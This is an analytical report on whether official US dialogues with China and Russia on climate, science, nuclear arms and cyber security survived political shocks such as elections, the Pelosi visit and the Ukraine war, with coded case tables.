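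Better relations between the two presidents have not put climate and science cooperation back on the agenda. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the outcomes of their September summit, which include the AI Dialogue and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo, but nothing on climate or science. The main energy result was a Chinese promise to buy 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, about 2 percent of China's coal imports. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026) reports that Belinda Schaepe, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, took Xi's silence on climate as a sign that China was looking for partners elsewhere. In November, the United States, China and Russia agreed to produce more refined oil, in the same week that the annual UN climate conference was heading towards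 ending without a formal pact (Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026)).

The table divides the whole period by calendar month, using the envoys' talks as the measure of contact in 2021 and 2022.

| Period | Official climate contact | Months | What ended the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2013 to Jan 2017 | Climate Change Working Group | 45 | US election |
| Jan 2017 to Apr 2021 | No standing body known | 51 | US election |
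| Apr 2021 to Aug 2022 | Envoys; new group announced | 16 | Pelosi visit |
| Aug to Nov 2022 | Suspended | 3 | Bali summit |
| Nov 2022 to Jan 2025 | Envoys; new group met twice | 26 | US election |
| Jan 2025 to Dec 2026 | None known | 23 so far | Not ended |

The channel was open for 87 of these 164 months. It was shut for 74 months because of elections and for three because of the Taiwan crisis.

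### Why elections did more damage than the crisis

After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, both governments still wanted a climate agreement and employed people to negotiate one. China had stopped the talks to punish Washington over Taiwan, so it could resume them as soon as Xi chose to improve relations, without changing its climate policy. In 2017 and 2025, the American government no longer wanted climate cooperation, so no concession by Beijing could have restored the talks. By the end of 2025, the United States had no office left to conduct them.

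The 2017 break ended only when another president took office, and the current break will probably last at least until January 2029. Liu Zhenmin, China's envoy, expected the second American withdrawal to be temporary, and Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute has urged both sides to prepare now for a "future" channel. But Li, in *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions*, also expects the next revival to be harder. China supplies about 80 percent of the world's solar equipment and more than 70 percent of its batteries and electric vehicles, and the United States has put up trade barriers against them. Beijing will want to know how Washington plans to cut emissions while restricting imports from the main supplier.

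A new group may also have no forum to report to. The trade and investment boards that the two governments created in 2026 are narrower and more transactional than the old S&ED, which covered climate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

Climate is an extreme case because the two American parties disagree about whether it deserves a policy at all. The naval safety talks went through the same change of administration in January 2025 without a visible break. An estimate based mostly on climate of how often dialogues survive a change of government would therefore be too low for subjects that both parties take seriously.

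### Revival or replacement

Whether the 2021 talks revived the 2013 channel depends on how the channel is defined. The subject and the leader of the Chinese side were the same, and the statement Kerry and Xie issued after their Shanghai talks recalled the two countries' joint role in bringing about the Paris Agreement. The Glasgow group, however, had a new name and its own list of topics, and it did not report to a yearly ministerial meeting. Someone running a smart grid project in 2016 would not have seen the new group as a continuation.

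Whether the channel lapsed under the five-year rule depends on what counts as its revival. The envoys met 50 complete months after Obama's last day in office, the governments announced the new working group after 57, and that group first met after 87. The channel lapsed if only working group meetings count, but it revived ten months before the limit if the envoys' talks count as its successor.

The coded table lists the channel as revived at 50 months under the rule on successors, because the envoys had the same remit and their governments tied the new talks to the old cooperation. A forecaster should still calculate the results with the channel coded each way, as revived and as dead. Counting every renamed body as new would add a death whenever a president renamed a forum. Channels would almost never lapse, though, if any later conversation about the climate counted as a revival, since two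 countries of this size will eventually discuss the subject again.

Whether the earlier work resumed is a more useful test of a dialogue's survival than whether the dialogue kept its name. The climate group kept its Glasgow name through the 2022 suspension, while drug cooperation returned from the same suspension under a new name. Climate officials resumed their relationship in 2021, but most of the value of the earlier projects had to be rebuilt.

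### The science and technology agreement

Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed the Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology in Washington on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations (Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024)). It is an umbrella agreement that sets general terms under which agencies and scientists arrange their own projects. The two governments have usually renewed it every five years, including in August 2018, under the Trump administration that had let the climate group disappear.

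The next renewal, due on 27 August 2023, took almost sixteen months. The United States and China extended the agreement by six months, then by another six in February 2024. The second extension expired on 27 August 2024 with no new text ready. On 13 December they signed a five-year renewal and backdated it to August, formally covering the 108 days since the extension had expired.

Yicai's *China, US Renew Science Pact for Another Five Years* attributes the delay in renewing the pact to divided opinion inside the United States. No foreign crisis caused it. Both supporters and critics thought the old text was outdated because it did not account for China's growing technological strength or the risks American researchers faced in China. The new version covers only basic research, excludes critical and emerging technologies, and adds protections for researchers and stronger data-sharing terms.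 Han and Razdan reported that these changes apparently did not satisfy the Republicans who opposed renewal.

The agreement nevertheless survived the change of government a month later. The State Department published the revised text in April 2025. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that hardly anyone paid attention amid a trade dispute and threats to revoke Chinese students' visas. Obscurity probably helped the agreement survive, because a president who wants to show that he has broken with his predecessor gains little by cancelling an agreement that few voters have heard of.

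China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) judged that the agreement had probably helped China more over the years, but that the United States now had more to learn because China leads in several fields.

However, a signed agreement is weak evidence of joint work, as the US-Soviet transportation agreement showed in 1980. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, among others, to its list of foreign institutions that it accuses of problematic activities. The list now has 130 names, 88 of them Chinese. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said in China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) that the listing would make research partnerships increasingly hard to sustain. He was speaking for the side that objects to the list, but a university department that depends on Pentagon grants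 has good reason to be cautious about a listed partner.

The timing of renewals also makes the agreement look more durable than it is. It needs a decision only once every five years, so most shocks occur when none is due. The 2018 renewal came 19 months after Trump first took office, and the 2023 renewal came 22 days after the end of the one-year window in which Pelosi's visit could count as a test. The current term ends in August 2029, about seven months after the next president takes office.

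### Work below the national governments

Some climate cooperation has continued without the US federal government. California signed a memorandum on low-carbon development with China's planning commission on 25 October 2023, during Governor Gavin Newsom's visit to Beijing. In *Partners in Action (II)*, a NewsChina interview from after Trump's second withdrawal order, Liu said that cooperation with California was going well. He accepted that contact between the two governments would suffer, but expected universities, local governments and private organisations to keep cooperating, especially on energy and the reuse of materials. Liu gave no figures, and as China's envoy he had reason to sound welcoming.

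Private experts have met more often than the official working group, which has held two meetings in five years. In 2022 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy and the Beijing Green Finance Association founded a Track 2 dialogue on climate trade and finance. It has since expanded to cover the energy transition and held its sixth round in New York in October 2026, according to NCUSCR's *Inside the U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Climate Finance and Energy Transition* (2026).

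The California memorandum and the Track 2 dialogue keep specialists in touch, which should shorten the time a future administration would need to restart official talks. But neither counts as a surviving channel, because neither connects the two national governments.

### The coded cases

The two climate rows for Pelosi's visit are alternatives, so only one should be counted. The 2021 working group met twice, four months apart, and on that schedule its next meeting was due around January 2025. If it still has not met by January 2027, it will count as hollowed out. The main rate excludes the science agreement rows, which begin in 2017, because no renewal fell due within a year of any of the three shocks.

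| Channel | Shock | Next due meeting | Who acted | Outcome within 12 months | Months to next meeting | State after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Working Group | Hacking charges, May 2014 | July 2014 | Nobody | Continued | 1 | Inactive since 2017 |
| Climate Change Working Group | Trump succeeds Obama, Jan 2017 (change of government) | Mid-2017 | US | Stopped without announcement | 50 (envoys); 87 (new group) | Revived through envoys; original body gone |
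| Climate envoys' talks | Pelosi visit, Aug 2022 | No fixed date | China, 5 Aug 2022 | Suspended, then revived | 3 | Due Aug 2027; inactive in 2026 |
| 2021 climate working group (alternative count) | Pelosi visit, Aug 2022 | No fixed date; had never met | China, 5 Aug 2022 | Suspended; first met 2024 | 21 | Due Aug 2027; inactive in 2026 |
| 2021 climate working group | Trump succeeds Biden, Jan 2025 (change of government) | About Jan 2025 | US | Missed | None in 22 | Due Jan 2030 |
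| Science and technology agreement | Trump succeeds Obama, Jan 2017 (change of government) | Aug 2018 (renewal) | Nobody | Not tested | 19 (renewed) | In force |
| Science and technology agreement | Pelosi visit, Aug 2022 | Aug 2023 (renewal) | Nobody | Not tested | 12 (short extension) | Due Aug 2027; in force in 2026 |
| Science and technology agreement | Trump succeeds Biden, Jan 2025 (change of government) | Aug 2029 (renewal) | Nobody | Not tested | None due | Due Jan 2030; in force in 2026 |

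## Nuclear talks: treaty commissions, negotiations and laboratory exchanges

The US-China climate talks rested on statements by presidents and envoys, so an administration that lost interest could stop attending without breaking a promise. Some nuclear channels were harder to leave because several arms treaties required Washington and Moscow to send delegations to a joint commission at least twice a year. The treaties did not require them to continue negotiating new limits or holding broader policy talks. Technical exchanges, such as the joint work of American and Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, were usually not required either.

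During political disputes, governments have tended to stop negotiations and policy talks and keep the treaty commission. The Reagan administration did this in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1983 and the Biden administration in 2022. But the most recent commission, under the New START treaty, did not meet after October 2021 and ended with the treaty in February 2026. By December 2026 the United States had no regular nuclear talks with either Russia or China. The main remaining contact was an exchange of routine messages about missile tests.

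### How the Standing Consultative Commission worked

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two US-Soviet agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Neither allowed one country to send inspectors to the other. Each government checked the other with satellites and radars, which could detect a new hole in the ground without showing what it was for, so the two sides needed a forum for asking each other about such findings.

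The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which met in Geneva. *SCC*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explains that the commission's members could take up complaints about compliance, interference with the other side's satellites and radars, amendments to the agreements and proposals for further limits. One side described an activity that worried it, and the other consulted its capital and replied, often at a later session. A satisfactory explanation closed the case. Otherwise the activity might quietly stop, or the two sides might write a clearer rule. The meetings were private, so neither government had to admit a mistake in public.

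Several early complaints ended with an explanation or a change in practice. American analysts suspected that some new Soviet silos were for extra missiles, but later accepted the explanation that they were launch control posts. After the Americans complained that the Soviet Union might be testing an air defence radar against ballistic missiles, the activity stopped. The Soviet side objected that the shelters American crews put over missile silos during building work blocked the view from space, and the US Air Force made them much smaller. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, his predecessor, reviewed the compliance record at a U.S. Senate (1979) hearing.

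A few months later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to delay its consideration of SALT II, the treaty that he and Leonid Brezhnev had signed the previous June, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The commission still met that autumn, and the delegations provisionally set their next session for 25 March 1981.

### The postponement of 1981

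By then Ronald Reagan was president, and his advisers were hostile to SALT. White House memoranda in the Reagan Library's *SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks)* folder show how differently the advisers treated the negotiations and the commission. In February Carnes Lord, of the National Security Council staff, wrote that SALT could not restart in the near future and that progress should depend on Soviet behaviour around the world. The Soviet news agency TASS had just attacked this policy, known as linkage, as a way of leading the talks into a blind alley.

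In the argument over the commission, Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, wanted to postpone its session by nine weeks, to 27 May, so that the administration could first decide whether to keep observing the 1972 agreements. He thought it senseless for the administration to attend its first formal meeting with the Soviet side on SALT without a considered position. He also wanted to announce the new date along with the postponement, to show that the United States was still committed to the process.

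Some of the strongest objections to a delay came from people who distrusted Moscow most. Two National Security Council aides, Robert Schweitzer and Sven Kraemer, reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, senior civilians in the Pentagon and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had serious reservations. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, told Reagan that a delay would give the Soviet Union a propaganda victory and alarm Congress and the allies just as the administration was asking for much more defence spending. It would also deprive the Americans of an early chance to raise Soviet violations. Allen nevertheless recommended the delay, "regrettably", after a newspaper column revealed that the administration was divided.

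The session took place. Bradsher (1981) reported in the Washington Star that the Americans had asked about Soviet tests of air defence missiles and about radars the Soviets might have built for missile defence. The response was something of a setback for the new administration but did not surprise officials who had dealt with the Soviets in the commission before.

The change of president therefore delayed the commission by about two months. Hawks could support the meeting because attending it did not imply goodwill and its purpose was to discuss complaints, of which they had many.

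The commission also survived the Polish crisis. It carried out the five-yearly review of the ABM Treaty from 9 November to 15 December 1982, according to the communiqué of the Standing Consultative Commission (1982). The session continued after Brezhnev died on its second day.

### The walkout of 1983

Two sets of missile negotiations were under way in Geneva when a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner on 1 September 1983. The intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) talks covered missiles based in or aimed at Europe, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) covered long-range weapons. Both continued after the shootdown, with the INF negotiators meeting again within a week and the START round opening in October.

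The Soviet delegation left the INF talks on 23 November 1983, the day after West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles. In December the Soviet side declined to set a date for the next START round. The two governments did not negotiate on nuclear arms again until 12 March 1985, more than fifteen months later, when they opened new talks covering intermediate-range and strategic arms as well as weapons in space.

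This is the best-known interruption in US-Soviet arms control, but the coding rules do not count it as a suspension caused by a political shock because the dispute was about the missiles under negotiation. The rules treat the talks as having continued after the airliner was shot down.

The Soviet government did not extend the walkout to the commission. It had reason to keep the commission going, because the ABM Treaty was its main legal argument against the missile defence research programme that Reagan had announced in March 1983, later nicknamed "Star Wars". The commission could still produce results, and in June 1985 it agreed on a new rule about operating air defence equipment during missile defence tests.

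The Standing Consultative Commission could not settle the hardest dispute of the 1980s, over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States called it a breach of the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989. The Reagan administration also began publishing its accusations, which weakened the privacy that had made earlier settlements easier. Duffy and Loukiantzev describe 1981 to 1987 as marked more by controversy over compliance than by progress, but they cite both the commission and the Incidents at Sea reviews as procedures that had resolved problems. The commission survived until the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

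### New START and its commission

The New START treaty, in force from 5 February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Unlike the 1972 agreements, it included inspections. Inspectors at a missile base received a list of the warheads on each deployed missile, then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The two governments also exchanged figures on their forces twice a year and notified each other whenever a missile or launcher changed status.

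The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) dealt with problems in carrying out New START. The treaty's protocol called for at least two sessions a year "unless otherwise agreed". Some exchanges could not happen without the commission. Each year, for example, the delegations had to agree on how many missile tests they would share flight data from.

Inspections and commission meetings under New START continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19, and the commission did not meet again until October 2021, in Geneva, four months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

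On 8 August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors until the two governments found a way for Russian inspectors to reach the United States despite Western sanctions. The commission was to discuss the inspections in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December. It was to meet there because Russia no longer regarded Switzerland as neutral after it joined the sanctions over the war, Bloomberg (2022) reported. Moscow withdrew on 28 November. It promised to propose new dates, according to Lee (2022) in *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks*.

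Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the change to the scheduled New START meeting was "not a cancellation, but a postponement". He gave both technical and political reasons, including the war in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022). The association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms treaties, blamed Moscow alone. The travel problem was real, but a meeting in Cairo was the obvious place to solve it.

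No new date was set. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally notified Washington that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notifications the same day. In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission, and Russia promptly refused. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) calls the suspension legally invalid and holds Russia solely responsible for the missed sessions. It also records that the United States responded by withholding its own data starting in March and its notifications starting in June.

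According to the report, American officials were highly confident at the end of 2024 that Russia had not gone far over the limits, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. They could not tell whether it had, because the breakdown had left them without inspections and declarations. That December, Russia repeated that it would observe the limits and declined to discuss the American concerns.

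New START expired on 5 February 2026. The presidents had used its one permitted extension, of five years, in 2021, so the commission would have ended on that date even if it had been meeting regularly. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The offer would have kept the limits but not the commission or the inspections.

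### Policy talks without a treaty

In June 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to start a strategic stability dialogue, a broad discussion of nuclear dangers and of what might follow New START. Officials met three times, the last in January 2022. The United States broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Later that year the Biden administration was ready to send a delegation to Cairo for a meeting of the New START commission.

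The US-China consultation had even less earlier dialogue to build on. On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo of China's foreign ministry in Washington for the first such meeting in nearly five years. She later admitted that "we didn't see much substantive progress" (Kuramitsu, 2024, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*). But she argued that it was unrealistic to expect any from a first conversation after such a gap, and that the two sides should start by explaining their questions to each other.

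In July 2024, eight months after the first round of US-China arms control consultations, China announced that it was holding off on a second round because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

China was more selective than in August 2022, and its drug, climate and maritime safety talks with the United States all went ahead in the second half of 2024. The nuclear consultation was probably the easiest to give up, because Beijing had never much wanted it. China maintains that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that they should cut theirs first. Washington wanted the talks more, so Beijing could show its displeasure by cancelling them and lose little itself. Biden and Xi Jinping still reached their understanding on AI and nuclear weapons that November.

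### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

American and Chinese weapons scientists began working together in the mid-1990s. The programme linked Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, with China's weapons institute, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, and other Chinese bodies. Scientists worked on locks, sensors and accounting methods to prevent theft of nuclear material, and on techniques for verifying arms control, not on weapon design. In Beijing in 1998, they demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material.

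The programme ended in 1999. That spring Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom the American authorities suspected of passing secrets to China. On 7 May American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On 25 May a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox published the Cox Report, in which it accused China of stealing design information about the most advanced American nuclear warheads. After these events, neither side had much interest in laboratory visits.

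The effects of the two events of May are hard to separate, but the espionage scandal better explains why the laboratory programme ended. China resumed senior military talks with the United States within eight months of the bombing, but the laboratory programme did not resume. The accusation concerned the institutions taking part, so any American official who approved a visit would have had to defend it to Congress. Joint work on protecting nuclear material resumed only around 2005, between the two governments' energy and nuclear agencies rather than under the weapons laboratories' programme.

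Laboratory links can survive political shocks if both the subject and the institutions are less sensitive. For instance, Soviet physicists working under the 1973 atomic energy agreement stayed at Fermilab after the invasion of Afghanistan, but Fermilab had no weapons secrets.

### Launch notifications

In September 1987 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The American centre opened on 22 March 1988 and began formal operations on 1 April, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. The centres' staff exchange the messages that arms agreements call for. They do not manage crises or replace the leaders' hotline.

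The most important messages concern missile tests. A test launch looks much like the start of an attack, so under an agreement of 31 May 1988 each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. The rule was originally part of the draft START treaty, but the two governments made it a separate agreement only weeks before signing, according to *Arms Control and Disarmament Agreements* (2021).

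That decision mattered in 2023, when Russia suspended New START. Notifications under that treaty stopped, but those under the 1988 agreement continued. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the British government, found that the 1988 arrangement was still operating. When a Russian submarine in the Sea of Okhotsk fired a missile on 28 October 2026, American observation aircraft were present. Their presence is consistent with a notification but does not prove one, because Russia had also issued public warnings to pilots three days earlier.

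Alberque and colleagues argue that modest, clearly defined agreements last, and that broad and intrusive ones usually fail. One that failed was a plan for a joint centre where American and Russian officers would share early warning data about launches. The two governments never got it running because they disagreed over missile defence and lacked trust. The launch notifications that have lasted require no visas or delegations, and neither side learns much from them that its satellites would not show within minutes. They also protect the sender by reducing the risk that the other side will mistake a test for an attack.

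China has had a similar agreement with Russia since 2009 but has refused one with the United States, citing the secrecy of its operations and the risk of helping American intelligence. Yet in September 2024, two months after halting the nuclear consultation, it told Washington in advance that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. This shows that China will sometimes give a warning while refusing to talk, though a single notice does not establish a regular channel.

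### Nuclear talks at the end of 2026

US-Russian talks have not restarted since New START expired. At meetings in Abu Dhabi around that time, the two sides reportedly discussed observing the treaty's limits for another six months and resuming negotiations. In February Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said Moscow would keep to the limits as long as Washington did. By August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) was reporting that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. The next month a Kremlin spokesman called talks long overdue, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026).

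American and Chinese officials have been holding quiet talks without a fixed forum. The talks mainly concern an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. CNN reported in October that the two sides had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites and that China had raised the idea first, according to AsiaOne's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, CNN reports* (2026). The visits could include the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which would revive something like the exchanges of the 1990s. But senior Chinese officials denied proposing any such visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

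Most of these conversations took place on the sidelines of meetings of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty. The five have consulted informally and infrequently since 2010, most recently in New York in the week of 5 October. On 8 October an American official repeated the testing allegation at a public event there, in a presentation that several diplomats found confrontational. A week later the Chinese embassy in Washington said that arms control consultations were possible if the United States respected Beijing's key interests, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026).

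On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on cutting arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals. One hopeful sign was that the remarks Xi released beforehand did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

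Under the coding rules, the Shenzhen promise does not revive any channel until a meeting follows. The quiet US-China talks are harder to classify because they concern a related subject. But neither government has announced a dated meeting or tied the talks to the 2023 consultation, so the consultation channel remains suspended.

### What the treaty duty changed

In 1981 the Reagan administration postponed SALT indefinitely but the treaty commission by only nine weeks. In 1983 the Soviet Union left the missile talks but stayed in the commission. In 2022 the Biden administration ended the stability dialogue but planned a treaty commission meeting in Cairo. In each case the dispute, the relationship and the decision makers were the same for both channels, so something about the channels must explain the different treatment.

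The schedule is part of the explanation. If the two sides have agreed to meet twice a year, cancelling means someone has to make the decision, give reasons and answer objections, as Haig found. A dialogue without a schedule can end because nobody proposes a date. If a treaty requires the meetings, the other side can also complain of a breach. The legal adviser who saved the 1980 Incidents at Sea review made that argument inside the Pentagon. Russia seems to have felt the same pressure in 2022, when it insisted that it had only postponed the Cairo session.

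A sceptic could reply that governments write compulsory meetings into agreements they already value, and would probably attend those meetings even without a legal duty. Russia's notifications support this objection. New START and the 1988 agreement both legally required Russia to send messages, and the same centre handled them. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the New START messages, which told the Americans about its forces, but kept sending the launch notices required by the 1988 agreement, which protect Russia too. Legal duty cannot explain that choice, because it applied to both.

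The treaty duty probably has a limited effect of its own. Russia kept sending New START notifications for a year after it invaded Ukraine, even while the United States was arming Ukraine, and stopped only through a formal act by its president. The stability dialogue, by contrast, ended almost immediately after the invasion. So a treaty duty can keep a channel open through the first months of a crisis, when governments are looking for things to cancel, but it does not protect the channel once one side decides the treaty is no longer worth keeping.

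### The coded cases

The table leaves out the five-power meetings, which involve more than two governments, and the Shenzhen dialogue, which has not met. As in the naval table, the main rate excludes rows marked "extra". It also excludes the laboratory row because the scandal concerned the channel's own subject. "Launch notices" are those under the 1988 agreement.

The New START notifications show a weakness in the twelve-month rule. They count as continued, but Russia stopped them four days after the twelve months ended.

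| Channel | Shock | Next due meeting | Who acted | Outcome within 12 months | Months to next meeting | State after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCC | Afghanistan, Dec 1979 | Spring 1980 | Nobody | Continued | 11 at most | Active |
| SCC | Reagan succeeds Carter, Jan 1981 (change of government; extra) | Mar 1981 | US | Continued, two months late | 4 | Active |
| SCC | Poland, Dec 1981 | Spring 1982 | Nobody | Continued | 10 at most | Active |
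| SCC | Korean airliner, Sept 1983 | Autumn 1983 | Nobody | Continued | Not known | Active |
| INF talks | Poland, Dec 1981 | Already in session | Nobody | Continued | Under 1 | Active, within the 1985 talks |
| INF talks | Korean airliner, Sept 1983 | Sept 1983 | Nobody | Continued; Soviet walkout in Nov over missiles | Under 1 | Treaty signed 1987 |
| START talks | Korean airliner, Sept 1983 | Oct 1983 | Nobody | Continued; no new date after Dec | 1 | Active, within the 1985 talks |
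| Laboratory exchange | Belgrade, May 1999 (Cox Report; own subject) | Not known | Not known | Stopped | None known within 60 | Lapsed |
| BCC | Crimea, Mar 2014 | 2014 (twice yearly) | Nobody | Continued | Not known | Active |
| BCC | Ukraine, Feb 2022 | 2022 (twice yearly) | Russia, Nov 2022 | Suspended | None in 47, to expiry | Expired Feb 2026 |
| New START notifications | Ukraine, Feb 2022 | Continuous | Russia, Feb 2023; US, June 2023 | Continued | No break until month 12 | Expired Feb 2026 |
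| Launch notices | Crimea, Mar 2014 | Each launch | Nobody | Continued | Not known | Active |
| Launch notices | Ukraine, Feb 2022 | Each launch | Nobody | Continued | Not known | Due Feb 2027; active in 2026 |
| Strategic stability dialogue | Ukraine, Feb 2022 | No fixed date | US | Suspended | None in 57 | Due Feb 2027; inactive in 2026 |
| US-China arms control consultation | Taiwan arms sales, July 2024 (extra) | No fixed date | China | Suspended | None dated in 28 | Due July 2029; informal talks in 2026 |

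## Cyber security talks

In the nuclear commissions, each side could check a complaint against a treaty text and its own satellite photographs. Officials who meet about hacking usually have neither, because intruders hide their work and governments deny ordering it. Since 2013 the United States has set up four official cyber bodies with China and two with Russia. There is no public record of any of them meeting since early 2022. The talks with China resumed once under a new name, then tapered off without an announcement. The talks with Russia stopped when it moved against Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

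### The working group of 2013 and the hacking charges

Secretary of State John Kerry announced a US-China cyber working group on 13 April 2013, the same day the two governments announced their climate group. Civilian and military officials first met in Washington on 8 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013). They discussed spying, the theft of intellectual property and how states should behave online. The Americans complained mainly that Chinese hackers were stealing from private companies. China denied this in public, but James Lewis of CSIS, a former US official, told a congressional hearing that month that in private the Chinese "aren't disavowing it anymore".

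The group met again in the first week of December. Adam Segal, who follows cyber policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that no public report of the discussion had appeared.

The group never held a third meeting. China suspended it on 19 May 2014, the day the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. A foreign ministry spokesman blamed American "lack of sincerity", according to China Daily's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (2014). Police cooperation on cybercrime, which had barely begun, also stopped, a senior American security official said in June (OODA Loop's *China cyber crime cooperation stalls after U.S. hacking charges* (2014)).

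Within weeks, US officials wanted to revive the group. A State Department official called its discussions "useful and important" in PBS's *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (2014). The officials who went to Beijing in July failed to restart them, according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014). The climate group delivered its yearly report to the same round of talks. The next round, a year later, listed 127 outcomes, and Segal (2015), in *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?*, found no cyber agreement among them.

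Some contact continued during the suspension. American diplomats and White House staff held informal cyber talks with Chinese officials, a State Department official told the Washington Free Beacon. A Track 1.5 dialogue between CSIS and a Chinese institute also continued, reaching its tenth round in January 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017).

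### The agreement of September 2015

In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later he and Xi announced in Washington that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for its companies' advantage. Each government would respond promptly to the other's requests for help with hacking cases, and a ministerial dialogue would meet twice a year to check that they did. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, which both governments practise.

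The attorney general and the homeland security secretary led the American side of the dialogue. The Chinese side included officials from the police, the justice ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian spy agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The ministers met on schedule at first, on 1 December 2015 (U.S. Department of Justice, *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues*, 2015), 14 June 2016 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue*, 2016) and 7 December 2016. At the third meeting they welcomed a new cybercrime hotline, planned regular exchanges of malware samples and recommended meeting once a year, with the fourth round in 2017 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues*,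 2016).

A separate Senior Experts Group discussed the rules of state behaviour. It first met in May 2016, with diplomats and defence officials present, and planned to meet twice a year (The Fiscal Times, 2016). No second meeting is on public record.

The presidents therefore replaced the suspended group after 16 months. The gap is coded as 18 months because the coding rules count to the first ministerial meeting. The 2013 group had handled theft, spying and rules together, whereas the ministers concentrated on crime and theft and left the rules to the experts. The ministerial dialogue still counts as the successor because it took over the subject that had caused the quarrel.

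### Whether the hacking fell

Detected intrusions did fall. The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that breaches by the China-based groups it tracked had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement and while the working group was suspended. The indictments may have started the decline, as may Xi's campaign against corruption and his reorganisation of the military, which made it harder for officers to hack for private profit. The threat of sanctions in 2015 probably reduced intrusions further.

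FireEye's count also covers only the break-ins that the company noticed. Hackers who chose fewer targets and hid better would produce the same graph, and the company described the remaining activity as more focused.

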